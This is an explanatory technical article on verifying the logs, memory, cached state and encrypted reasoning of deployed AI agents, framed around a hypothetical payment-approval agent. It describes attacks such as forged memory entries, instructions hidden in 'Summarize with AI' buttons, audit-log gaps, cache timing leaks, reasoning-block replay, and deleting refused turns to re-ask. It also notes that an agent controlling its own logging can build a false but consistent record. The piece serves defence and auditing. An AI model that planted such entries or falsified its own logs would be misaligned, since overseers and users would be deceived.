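# Verifying the integrity of model state and retrieved context in deployed AI systems

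## What state does a deployed AI system carry, and what would verifying it mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using a large set of numbers, called weights, that were fixed during training. A deployed AI system combines the model with ordinary software. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, as Rahman and Kim (2026) explain in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, so the software has to supply the instructions, the conversation so far, notes from earlier sessions and any documents with each call. The machines that run the model also keep intermediate results to avoid recomputing them. Together, these inputs and stored results make up the system's state, meaning everything besides the weights that the next output depends on.

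Verifying that state means checking, from outside, that the material used to produce an answer matches the material in the log. The provider runs the model and usually writes the log. The verifier checks the provider's claims and can be a client, an auditor, a regulator or another program.

Courts could already use such checks. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to the affidavit in *United States v. Rinderknecht*, which cited the defendant's ChatGPT queries as a sign of intent, and to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, where the plaintiffs submitted whole conversation records. The authenticity of those records rested on seized devices, later admissions, or the assumption that nobody had tampered with the platform's logs, with no cryptographic check in any of the cases.

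### One payment request

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to approve payments to its suppliers. An agent is a model that works in a loop: it asks for an action, such as a search, receives the result, and continues until it has an answer. The program that runs the loop is the harness. An invoice for €48,000 comes in, payable to a bank account that the supplier changed last month. Before it calls the model, the harness gathers

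- a system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions for approving or holding a payment;
- a stored memory note from an earlier session, according to which someone phoned the supplier on 3 March and confirmed the new account;
- a policy page, fetched by search, with the rule that any payment above €25,000 to a changed account needs such a phone call first;
- the model's own reasoning from a previous step, where it matched the invoice to a purchase order.

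The harness sends all this to the provider's server, which arranges it into one long text and converts the text into tokens. A token usually stands for a word or part of a word, and the model receives it as an integer that indexes a fixed vocabulary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines the context as the set of tokens from which the model produces its answer. Every model has a limit on how many tokens it can take.

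At this point the company can no longer see the exact text the model receives. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the client supplies the tool definitions, the instructions and the conversation, but the server decides the order of the opening items and controls the content of the system message (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). An exact copy of what the client sent therefore doesn't show exactly what the model received. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about test runs, where the context is split across the benchmark, the harness and the provider.

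The client holds some of the state in a form it cannot read. In Codex, the server returns the model's earlier reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block, and the client sends the block back with the rest of the history on the next call. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is also encrypted. Anthropic's Claude Code instead has the model summarise the conversation in words. With either method, the model continues from a condensed version of the conversation, so a log of the original messages no longer matches its context.

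On the server, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token at each of its layers, a key and a value, which it uses when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in a KV cache. Each new prompt in the loop normally begins with the whole of the previous one, so the server can reuse the stored numbers and compute only the new part. By the second step, the model is therefore working from stored numbers instead of the text of the policy page. A machine should have computed those numbers from that text earlier, but may not have.

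The model then answers that the payment should be approved because the supplier has confirmed the account by phone. The harness releases the money, and a log records some of what happened, depending on how it is configured. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software monitoring, recommends recording the name of the model that responded, the token counts and the number of tokens that came from a cache. Instructions, inputs and outputs are not recorded by default because they are large and often sensitive, and recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. A company that kept the defaults would know that a call took place, which model responded and how many tokens were used, but would have no copy of the note, the policy page or the reasoning.

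*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, a research framework for auditing agents that keeps fuller logs. It stores the complete context that the harness assembles before each call, the request as sent, and every step in a memory's lifecycle, from selection to later modification. It also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, since a name may not correspond to one stable model. But TRACE runs in the harness, so it cannot record what the server does to the request after it arrives.

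### Hashes, codes, signatures and commitments

Four cryptographic tools turn up in nearly every scheme for protecting such a log.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The definitions in *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, require that finding two different inputs with the same output be infeasible, so the hash works as a fingerprint of the file. If one digit of the €48,000 changes, the hash no longer matches. A hash does not show who computed it or when, and a person who can replace both the record and its hash can do so undetected.

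A message authentication code, or MAC, is a checksum that depends on both a secret key and the data. The writer and the checker share the key, and anyone without it who alters the record cannot produce a matching code. A MAC does not show which key holder made it, so NIST's *message authentication code (MAC)* says that it provides authenticity and integrity but not non-repudiation, meaning proof of origin that would convince a third party.

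A digital signature lets an auditor hold a provider to a record it signed, because only the provider has the private key used to sign it and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature does not show that the record is true, or that the provider signed every record it should have.

A commitment is a short value that a party publishes now to fix data it may reveal later. A simple way to make one is to put a random string in front of the data and hash the two together. When the party reveals both, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the data is the same. The random string keeps the data secret until then. Without it, if the data were a payment, a reader who guessed that it was a whole number of euros below €100,000 could hash every candidate and find the match in moments. A commitment does not show that the data was right when the party committed to it,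 or that the party gave everyone the same commitment. A provider can cover a whole log with a single commitment by arranging the records in a tree of hashes, known as a Merkle tree.

### Five claims that people run together

When a provider states that its log matches what the system did, it may mean any of these:

1. The record is unchanged since someone wrote it.
2. The record is complete, and everyone who asks sees the same one.
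3. The model really read it, in the sense that this content entered the computation behind the answer.
4. The output followed from it: the answer is what this model, with these settings, computes from this context.
5. The content is true, or came from someone with the authority to put it there.

The tools above bear most directly on the first claim. Each claim can be true while the next is false, so verifying the first does not establish the rest, though it is easy to assume that it does.

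If the payment log carried a signed hash for every entry, all in order, but had no entry for the policy page, every check would still pass. Something close to this happened with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's stored files. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's audit records include references to the files it accessed. In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, noticed that some accesses were missing. He then found that he could cause the gap at will by asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. The heise online article *AI assistant* adds that the log did receive an entry, but an empty one. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Nobody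 had tampered with the log, so hashing and signing each line would not have revealed the gap.

The other half of the claim, that everyone sees the same record, can fail even when each copy looks intact. Xing and colleagues design their system to guard against a server that shows different histories of one account to different devices. In the payment case, the provider could show the company a log with the memory note and show the auditor a log without it, and each log would be internally consistent.

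A log can also be complete and identical for everyone even though the model never received part of what it lists. Suppose the search returned the whole policy page and the log recorded all of it, but the harness cut the text at a length limit, removing the phone-call rule in the last paragraph. In their study of agent memory, *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) mark an entry as "clipped" if only its beginning reached the model. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) expresses the relation as E ≤ R ≤ W, where W is 1 if a memory is in the store, R is 1 if a search returns it, and E is 1 if it appears in the prompt. A memory in the prompt must therefore have come from the store, but evidence that a memory was stored or retrieved doesn't show that it reached the prompt.

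Bugs can cause the same failure. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic shipped a change meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Users noticed that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. A payment agent with this fault would lose its comparison of the invoice and purchase order, though a log of past messages might still contain it.

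The mismatch can also be in the model's cached keys and values, where reading the text would not reveal it. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines fleets of servers that share them. Two servers may run the same base model with different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fit a model to a particular task. In the setups studied, the shared cache looked up entries by the text and some coarse facts about the model, but ignored the adapter. A request could therefore reuse keys and values that another adapter had produced from identical text. The logged and submitted text would match exactly, even though the model had used the wrong values. Accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.64, and the software raised no error.

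Even if the right context entered the computation, the answer may not be what the named model produced from it. The provider may have run a smaller, cheaper model, or a program between the model and the harness may have changed the model's "hold" to "approve". The fourth claim rules out both cases, but it concerns the context as a whole. Determining whether the memory note in particular led to the approval is a separate and harder problem.

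Xu and colleagues examined whether coding agents use the memories delivered to them, drawing on 8,000 recorded runs across three memory systems. A judging model compared each delivered memory with what the agent could already see, then followed the agent's later actions. Most delivered entries were judged irrelevant to the task, and between 51% and 80% of the relevant ones were judged unused, depending on the system. These judgments are based on observed behaviour, so they do not establish what the agent would have done without the memory. A mention of the memory in the agent's answer would not establish this either. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* treats such a mention as observable output, not as evidence of what caused the decision.

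Finally, a memory entry can pass all the earlier checks and still record something that never happened. Rahman and Kim tested this kind of forgery. In one of their three scenarios, an agent must confirm with the user before completing a purchase, and the attacker writes into its memory that the user has already confirmed. With no defence, blunt forgeries succeeded in all 180 trials on each of three models, pooled over the scenarios. Subtler wording worked in 295 of 300 trials on GPT-4o but only 133 of 300 on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which often missed the hint. All three models are now old, but this difference gives little reason to expect that better reading comprehension will fix the problem. Signing the entry would not have helped, because the attacker acts through a component that has permission to write, so the false entry would carry a valid signature.

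Whether a stored note is true and whether the user authorized it are also separate questions. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the instructions tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Even if the company deserves that trust, the user never decided to store the note.

The five claims are listed in this order for convenience, and each one does not necessarily depend on the one before it. For example, if somebody phoned the supplier but the provider later deleted the log, the payment would be correct but impossible to check.

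### Who might break the match

Whether a check is useful depends on what the verifier is guarding against. This could be an outside attacker with no rights on the system, another tenant (a different customer whose requests run on the same machine or share its cache), the client, the provider itself, or an ordinary bug, which can cause a mismatch without anyone intending it.

If the provider attaches a message authentication code (MAC) to every record, using a key that only it holds, the same check can be tried on each record.

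A message authentication code works well against tampering by the client. A Codex client sends the full history back with every call, so a dishonest client could add an invented approval to an earlier message. Xing and colleagues note that clients can also forge screenshots and edit exported conversations. Without the key, the client cannot produce a valid code for the altered text.

The same code does not protect the company against the provider, which can rewrite last month's log and compute new codes for it. The company lacks the key, so it cannot check the old codes either. Signatures help somewhat. The provider can still sign a false record, but it cannot disown the record later, and two conflicting signed versions are themselves evidence against it. To prevent the provider from replacing old records undetected, someone else must hold a commitment to them made before the dispute began.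 To learn which model the provider ran, the verifier needs other evidence, such as a repeat of the computation or an attestation, which is a statement signed by hardware about the software it loaded.

An outside attacker may never touch the log. If he breaks into the memory store and edits the note about the phone call, the MAC check fails. But he can also plant the note through a web page or a hijacked plugin, in which case the harness saves it as usual and the provider attaches a valid MAC.

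Another tenant can cause problems through the shared cache, which a code on the text does not cover. One customer's adapter can distort the cached state another customer's model uses, even if neither customer intends harm. A malicious tenant can also use the cache to spy. Song and colleagues found that when the shared cache ignored the markers meant to keep customers apart, an observer could pick out a victim's prompt from a list of candidates with 93% accuracy by timing the responses to its own requests. A rival who suspected that the manufacturer was paying a certain supplier could test the guess this way. Even a perfect comparison of state and log would miss this leak, because it creates no mismatch between them.

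Bugs are in one respect the easiest of these to catch, because they aren't designed to evade checks. A verifier who reruns or inspects a random sample of requests will eventually find a frequent bug. A MAC doesn't help if the record was already wrong when the MAC was computed, as with Copilot's empty entries. Sampling fails against a provider that can predict which requests the verifier will pick, since the provider can handle those correctly and do as it likes with the others.

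## How can a log prove that its records are unchanged and complete?

Hashing each record separately would not reveal a missing one, because anyone who removes a record can remove its hash as well. A hash chain links the records. The provider hashes the first record, then hashes the second record together with the first hash, and continues in this way:

h₁ = H(record 1)  
h₂ = H(h₁, record 2)  
h₃ = H(h₂, record 3)

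If record 2 is the memory note about the phone call on 3 March and the provider edits it, h₂ changes, and so does every hash after it. Deleting a record, inserting one or swapping two has the same effect. The last hash therefore commits the provider to the whole history, and a company that saved that hash on the day of the payment can use it to check the full log years later.

Without that saved hash, the chain offers little protection against the provider, which can edit the note, recompute all the later hashes and present a valid chain. The provider can also drop the last ten records, because a valid chain remains valid when its end is removed.

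Chains are also slow to check. To confirm that an old record is covered by the latest hash, the verifier has to follow every link between them. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that this could take 800 MB of data for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 KB for the tree it proposes.

### Proofs from a tree of hashes

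To build a Merkle tree, the provider hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, the root. With seven records the tree looks like this, where h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together:

```
                  root
               /        \
          h1234          h567
          /    \         /   \
       h12     h34     h56    h7
       / \     / \     / \
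      h1  h2  h3  h4  h5  h6
```

To show that record 4 is in the log, the provider sends the record and an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes h3, h12 and h567. The verifier hashes the record to get h4, then hashes together h3 and h4 to get h34, h12 and h34 to get h1234, and h1234 and h567 to get the root. If the result equals the root that the verifier already holds, the record is in the log at that position.

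The proof contains one sibling hash for each level of the tree. A log of 2²⁰ records (about a million) has 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree and therefore 32 bytes to the proof.

A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that a log still begins with the same records after it has grown. Say the company saved the root when the log had three records, and the log now has seven. The provider sends h3, h4, h12 and h567. The company combines h12 and h3 to rebuild the old root. It then combines h3 and h4 into h34, combines h12 with h34, and combines the result with h567 to get the new root. If the first result matches the saved root and the second matches the log's current root, the first three records are the same in both logs. For a million records, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

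The example follows Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *RFC 9162*, which specifies a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. The log also puts one byte in front of a record before hashing it, and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a record. The leaves can hold any data, so a provider can commit to a collection of documents in the same way.

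Crosby and Wallach have the log's keeper sign and publish a new root after every event. Their prototype processed 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done on other hardware. They also attach attributes to the events so that a search result can be proved complete. An auditor could ask for every logged payment above €25,000 and confirm that the provider had left none out. With the same technique, the provider can delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

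The proofs don't deter a provider that expects nobody to ask for them. Crosby and Wallach therefore require clients to pass each new root to auditors immediately. At least one auditor must check each root, and at least one must be honest.

### Protecting old entries after a key is stolen

An outside attacker poses a different problem. Suppose the company's harness protects its log with a message authentication code, and someone breaks into the machine on 20 March. He finds the key there and can rewrite the entry for 3 March with a valid code. A log has forward integrity if a stolen key is useless for changing entries written before the theft. Bellare and Yee defined the property formally in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a computationally cheap way to achieve it, and their earlier paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs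 on Untrusted Machines* sets out the steps:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀.
2. For each new entry, the logging machine extends a hash chain and computes a code on the newest hash with the current key.
3. It then hashes the key to get the next one, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases the old key.

The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can derive every later key and check any entry. The attacker finds only the current key and cannot reverse the hash to get earlier ones. He can delete old entries but cannot write replacements that pass the check, and the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time it receives the log. The scheme also derives a separate encryption key for each entry, so the trusted machine can let an auditor read some entries but not change them.

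The attacker can keep writing new entries with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey write that once he controls the machine, no security measure can stop him from making it log whatever he wants. How much he can falsify depends on how often the machine sends its log elsewhere.

The scheme also assumes that the logging machine was honest at the start and erased its keys. A provider that secretly kept A₀ could rederive every key and rewrite the log from the first entry. Crosby and Wallach instead treat the log's keeper as untrusted from the beginning and rely on auditors who hold signed roots. Forward integrity therefore suits a harness that the company runs itself but an intruder might take over. If the provider keeps the log, someone else must hold the signed roots.

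### Different logs for different people

A provider can show the company and the auditor different logs by building a separate tree for each and signing both roots. Inclusion and consistency proofs all succeed within each tree, so neither party can detect this split view alone.

If the provider has shown the company and the auditor conflicting logs, they can discover it by exchanging signed roots, a practice known as gossip. If the two roots cover the same number of records but differ, they have proof against the provider. If one log is longer, they ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the provider cannot produce. A root and a typical signature together take about 100 bytes, so the exchange uses almost no bandwidth. But the two parties have to know about each other and use a channel that the provider doesn't control. Alternatively, the provider can publish each root where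 everyone will see the same one.

Certificate Transparency shows how this works on a large scale, and where it is weak. A website proves its identity to browsers with a certificate from a certification authority. If an authority wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the bank might never find out. With public logs, the bank can search for certificates it did not request. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack these timestamps, and requiring timestamps from several logs makes it harder for an authority and a log operator to collude.

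Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around the auditing by showing different views to different clients. Gossip would expose this, but they leave it undefined and describe it as an area of active research. They conclude that clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party, although the trees were meant to make that trust unnecessary.

### Conversations that branch

Conversations with a chatbot don't fit these logs well. They are private, so strangers can't audit them, and they don't grow only at the end. A user can edit an earlier message and continue from there, ask for a second answer to the same question, or delete a whole conversation. If the server overwrites the old message, the hash chain breaks just as it would after tampering. If the server adds the new version at the end, someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that the model had read everything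 before it, including the exchanges that followed the original message, which the model never saw.

In June 2026 Xing and colleagues proposed Verifiable Conversation Transcript, or VCT, which gives each of these operations a defined effect on three tiers of hashes. The lowest tier consists of exchanges, each of them a question with its answer. The server computes the hash of an exchange as

H(parent hash, question, answer, model settings, file information, time)

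where the parent is the previous exchange in the same line of conversation. If the user asks for a new answer, the new exchange gets the same parent as the old one, and the chain splits into two branches. The middle tier is a Merkle tree over the final hashes of all the branches in a conversation. The top tier is a Merkle tree over the roots of all the conversations in the account, so a changed word in any branch changes the account's root.

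A linear log could also handle branches if it recorded operations, such as "new answer to exchange 3", with a pointer to the parent. A verifier would have to replay all the operations to learn what the account contains now, whereas VCT's root commits to the current contents directly. But VCT can't use the ordinary consistency proof, which requires old leaves to stay unchanged, and it needs a separate proof for each type of operation.

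Both the server and the user's device sign the account root. After each exchange, the server sends the new root with a proof that only the expected part of the tree has changed. The device checks the proof against the last root it accepted and then adds its own signature. The server can't rewrite the history alone, because it can't forge the user's signature, and the user can't later deny an exchange. Together they could still sign a false history. Xing and colleagues leave such collusion out of their analysis. A regulator who suspected both a company and its provider would need an older root from a third party.

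To delete a conversation, the server replaces its root with a hash of a deletion label, the old root and the time. It can then erase the text. Anyone who kept a copy can still show that it matches the old root, which is evidence that the conversation existed. A device can only delete from the latest state of the account, and the other devices have to accept the deletion before they add anything. This prevents one device from adding a message to a conversation that another has just deleted.

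The user's devices check for split views by exchanging their signed roots over an encrypted channel. Every device first has to synchronise, and the user has to stop chatting during the comparison, because otherwise an ordinary delay would look like a split view. A user with only one device cannot make this comparison.

The procedure for proving a fork to an outsider can implicate an honest server, because it accepts any two different account roots as proof if each carries valid signatures from the user and the server. An honest account gets a new signed root with every update, so a user could present Monday's and Tuesday's roots and accuse the server of keeping two histories. The server could defend itself with its record of the changes in between, and an outsider should ask for that record before deciding. Crosby and Wallach avoid the problem by including a version number in every signed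 root.

VCT records only part of the system's state. An exchange has fields for the question, the answer, the model settings and uploaded files, but none for the system prompt, stored memories or search results. In the payment case, a perfect VCT record could contain the request and the approval without the policy page or the note about the phone call. Users can also share selected exchanges, which both parties sign as a separate chain. The recipient can tell whether anyone has altered the selection afterwards, but not what the user left out.

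Xing and colleagues timed a Python prototype on an Intel laptop processor, running most operations 50 times. The times in milliseconds were:

| Operation | At most one conversation, short text | 100 conversations, short text | 20 conversations, 21 KB per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exchange, branch or conversation, or delete one | about 0.3 | 6.8–7.4 | 8.5–9.1 |
| Merge changes from several devices | about 0.3 | 18.5 | 58.3 |
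| Compare roots between two devices | about 0.3 | 0.31–0.34 | 0.31 |

These times leave out the network, the disk and the model. A language model usually takes seconds to answer, so a user would not notice a 9-millisecond delay. Most of the increase with longer text comes from hashing it again, which the prototype does more often than necessary.

The 20-conversation account needed 20,896 bytes of extra storage, regardless of message length. That was 0.9% of the text when each exchange contained 21 KB, and 299% when the messages were placeholders of about 41 bytes. The low figure therefore depends on long messages and attached file details, and an account full of one-line questions would fall between the two. Xing and colleagues did not test accounts that people had used for years, where old roots and signatures pile up.

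The prototype also omits the distinguishing bytes that Laurie and colleagues require for records and pairs. A production version should restore them.

### A vendor's draft and the legal duty

Companies have begun to propose their own formats. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), short for Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, describes a file that packages an agent's session with a hash chain, a signature and a small program that checks them. Despite its name, it is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard. It is an individual submission from the company SwarmSync.AI and expires on 8 March 2027.

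The draft's hash chain covers the tool's name, the type of action, its cost, the time and some identifiers. It leaves out the action's inputs and outputs so that software can shorten or redact them later. Someone could therefore change the bank account in the logged payment from the supplier's to their own, and the checking program would still report the session as unmodified, even though the draft promises that a recipient can verify every action. The signature is optional, and without one or a saved copy of the final hash, anyone can edit the log and recompute the chain undetected. Because the public key comes inside the same file, even a valid signature doesn't identify the signer unless the recipient already knows the key.

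Stone presents the format as a way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires logs but demands much less of them than the format provides. Article 12 says that high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system once it is on the market, and to monitor how it operates in use. For remote biometric identification, the article also sets minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs under their control for at least six months.

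Neither article mentions hashes, signatures or any other protection against later changes, so an ordinary text file that the provider can edit could satisfy the wording of both. The payment agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, because that category mainly covers areas such as hiring, individuals' credit scores, law enforcement and the safety of regulated products. The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

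### Records that are false or were never made

These methods protect a record only after someone commits to it. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client can insert garbage, which their log will preserve. Stone concedes that an agent in control of its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start, and recommends handing the logging to a separate process. This helps only if that process observes the actions itself, because a process that relies on the agent's account will sign the same false entries.

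Missing records are easier to prove when two parties witness the event. In Certificate Transparency, the submitter holds a signed timestamp and can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log's operator can't provide the proof, the timestamp is evidence of the omission. A model provider could return a similar receipt for every call, which would let the company prove that a call was missing from the log.

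Nobody outside the server holds a receipt for events that happen only on it. When Microsoft's Copilot read a file without recording the access, customers had nothing to compare with the log. VCT has a similar but smaller gap, because an exchange enters the history only after the server answers. If the payment agent sends a request and the server fails to answer, the signed history does not record the request.

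To detect a false entry, the verifier needs a second source that the writer does not control. If an entry says that someone phoned the supplier on 3 March, that source could be the telephone company's call records, or a separate ledger of the actions the software executed, as in Rahman and Kim's Proof-of-Execution Memory.

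## How do providers check reasoning that is handed back to them?

The company holds the model's reasoning as an encrypted block between calls, and the provider checks the block when the company sends it back. This reverses the roles in an ordinary log, where the provider keeps the records and the company wants to check them.

The provider could avoid this by storing the reasoning on its own servers, but many API conversations are stateless, meaning that the server keeps no record of them between calls. Some customers choose this for privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company will not retain their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. If the payment agent asks for a purchase order and waits for the result, only the client can hold the agent's reasoning until the next call. Google's *Thought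 signatures* compares the block to a "save state" from which the model resumes. Without it, the model's context would include the request for the purchase order but not the reasons for it.

### Genuine blocks in the wrong conversation

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which does two things with a secret key k. It turns the reasoning into unreadable ciphertext, c, and it computes a tag, t, which works like the message authentication codes described earlier. In simplified form:

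c = Encrypt(k, reasoning)  
t = MAC(k, c)

If the client alters the block, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects it.

But this tag doesn't depend on where the block turns up. An untouched block from Monday's conversation still has a valid tag in Tuesday's, so a client can copy it across without breaking any cryptography. This is a replay, in which someone presents old, genuine data as if it belonged to the current context. To prevent it, the provider has to include the context in the tag:

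t = MAC(k, c, H(everything before the block), model, account)

The server now computes the tag from the history it has just received, and the result matches only if that history is the same as when the model produced the block.

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks had this protection, and described the results in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). Every altered block produced an error. Unaltered blocks did not, whether he sent them later in the same session, in a different session or from a different account. OpenAI's API also accepted them across different models, while Anthropic's was stricter.

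An accepted block shows that the server could decrypt it, but the model may still have ignored the contents. Green looked for signs that the model had read the replayed reasoning and usually found none. In one test, though, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and when Green replayed that block in a new session on another account, the number appeared unprompted.

Green concluded that each provider was probably protecting everyone's reasoning with a single key. However, Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Incident Report*, describe failures three months earlier in LiteLLM, a program that spreads a customer's requests over several accounts, in which OpenAI's API rejected reasoning blocks that came from another organization. The API returned an error about a mismatched organization identifier, which Kankute and colleagues took to mean that every organization has its own key. A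 server with one key could produce the same error by checking an identifier stored in the block, but then it should have rejected Green's blocks too. Perhaps his accounts belonged to the same organization, or OpenAI ran the check on only some of its systems.

Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI told him it couldn't reproduce them, and Anthropic said it saw no security implications in replays. He still recommended that both companies stop blocks from working across sessions or accounts. In August 2026 he added that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack.

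### Anthropic's preserved thinking

Anthropic now binds blocks to their context on its newer models. Its developer documentation, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, lists what a block depends on:

- everything before it, which means the system prompt, the list of tools and every earlier message;
- the model, since each model can read blocks from only some of the others;
- the account, for blocks from certain models.

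If the earlier material has changed, the API returns an error unless the client has told it to drop the failing blocks. If the model or account is wrong, the API drops the block without an error and doesn't charge for it. When the API drops a block, the model answers without that reasoning, and a field in the response lists the dropped blocks.

In a help article with the same title, Anthropic explains that the purpose is to hinder distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's output. The company says that unauthorised campaigns commonly alter earlier turns of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning, and that they can use thousands of fake accounts. It started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. The coverage is still uneven:

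| Model | Accounts subject to the check on earlier material | Block also tied to an account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Those created on or after 31 August 2026 | No |

An auditor would need to know the model and the age of the account before treating an accepted block as evidence that the history is unchanged.

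### Which edits pass

Suppose a clerk has completed three turns with the payment agent, which runs on Claude Fable 5.2. The clerk first asked whether the invoice matched a purchase order, then whether the policy allowed payment to a changed account, and finally reported the phone call of 3 March. The model reasoned before each answer, which produced blocks R1, R2 and R3. The company now sends a fourth message together with the history. The check gives these results, depending on what the harness has done to that history:

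| Change to the history | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | passes | passes | passes |
| The third message now gives 4 March as the date of the call | passes | passes | fails |
| The second message has new wording | passes | fails | fails |
| The list of tools includes a new tool | fails | fails | fails |
| R1 is missing | – | passes | passes |

Each block depends on what came before it, so a change affects only later blocks. The company can leave out R1 if no tool call is in progress. It couldn't leave out only R2, because Anthropic's *Thinking* forbids removing a block between two that the client keeps.

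A client can also delete turns from the end of the conversation. If the model refused the payment in the third turn, the clerk could delete that whole turn, ask again in different words, and repeat this until the model approved. R1 and R2 would pass every time, since nothing before them had changed. Binding a block to its past cannot show that the history is the latest one, a property called freshness. A stateless server has no record of the deleted turn, so an auditor would need a separate log of every call to discover the earlier refusals.

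Legitimate software makes many of the edits that the check rejects. For example, Codex and Claude Code condense long conversations, which is called compaction. Replacing the first two turns with a summary would make R3 fail, because the text before it would be different. Anthropic considers this the most likely reason customers would have to change their software. It now offers compaction through its API, which can summarise older turns while keeping the most recent ones word for word. Another new feature lets a client add or remove tools during a conversation without editing earlier turns. Both features are in beta.

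Deleting private information is harder, because the model may have repeated it in a reasoning block, which the company cannot read. If the clerk's second message contained an employee's home telephone number, removing it from that message might leave a copy in a later block. Anthropic tells developers to remove every block after the first place where such information appears. A company that kept the blocks for a future audit could be storing personal data that it believed it had deleted.

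Switching models can also make the client's log differ from what the model read. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 can read those from Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API. If a program moves the conversation from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, perhaps because Fable 5.1 refused a request, the client will log all three blocks as sent, but Opus 5.5 will receive none of them. The client therefore also needs to log the response's list of dropped blocks.

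### What OpenAI and Google do

OpenAI now removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another organization, a different model family or a less capable model. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes reasoning if the client has edited or inserted material earlier in the conversation, or if the application's identifier for its end user has changed. The request still succeeds, and the response gives the reason for each removal. OpenAI, too, describes these rules as safeguards against distillation.

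Under OpenAI's rule about earlier material, however, deleting a whole item, such as a message, doesn't by itself trigger the removal if the client leaves the other items unedited. The company could delete the clerk's second message, about the payment policy, and the model could still receive R3. An accepted block on OpenAI's API is therefore evidence that nobody rewrote or inserted earlier material, but not that the history is complete. Anthropic's rule is stricter because later blocks pass only if clients add to the conversation without changing or deleting what is already there.

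An OpenAI model might not use the reasoning handed back to it, even when that reasoning is valid. By default, models released before GPT-5.6 use only reasoning from the current turn, so they would not use R1, R2 and R3 when the clerk sent a fourth message. Newer models can use reasoning from earlier turns. The response includes the setting that applied, and the log should record it too.

Google's blocks, called thought signatures, work only with the same conversation history, a compatible model and the same customer project. If any of these don't match, the service leaves the reasoning out of the context and still processes the request, according to *사고 서명*, the Korean edition of Google's documentation. A damaged signature causes an error, and so does a missing one if the model needs it to continue after a tool call. The signatures never expire.

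Google also lets developers skip the check for tool calls that its API did not generate, such as those in a conversation imported from a model without signatures. Developers put a special value where the signature would be, though Google warns that this makes the model perform worse. The exception also lets a client add a call the model never made, so an auditor who finds a search for the policy page in the history would have to look for a real signature before concluding that a Gemini model had requested it.

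### Who can rely on the result

These checks benefit the provider most, since it holds the key, runs the check and learns whether the client has altered the earlier context. Even a provider that keeps no copy of the conversation can recognise its model's own reasoning and decide whether to use it. An agent's memory store usually has no equivalent check, so an attacker who can write to it may be able to plant forged reasoning.

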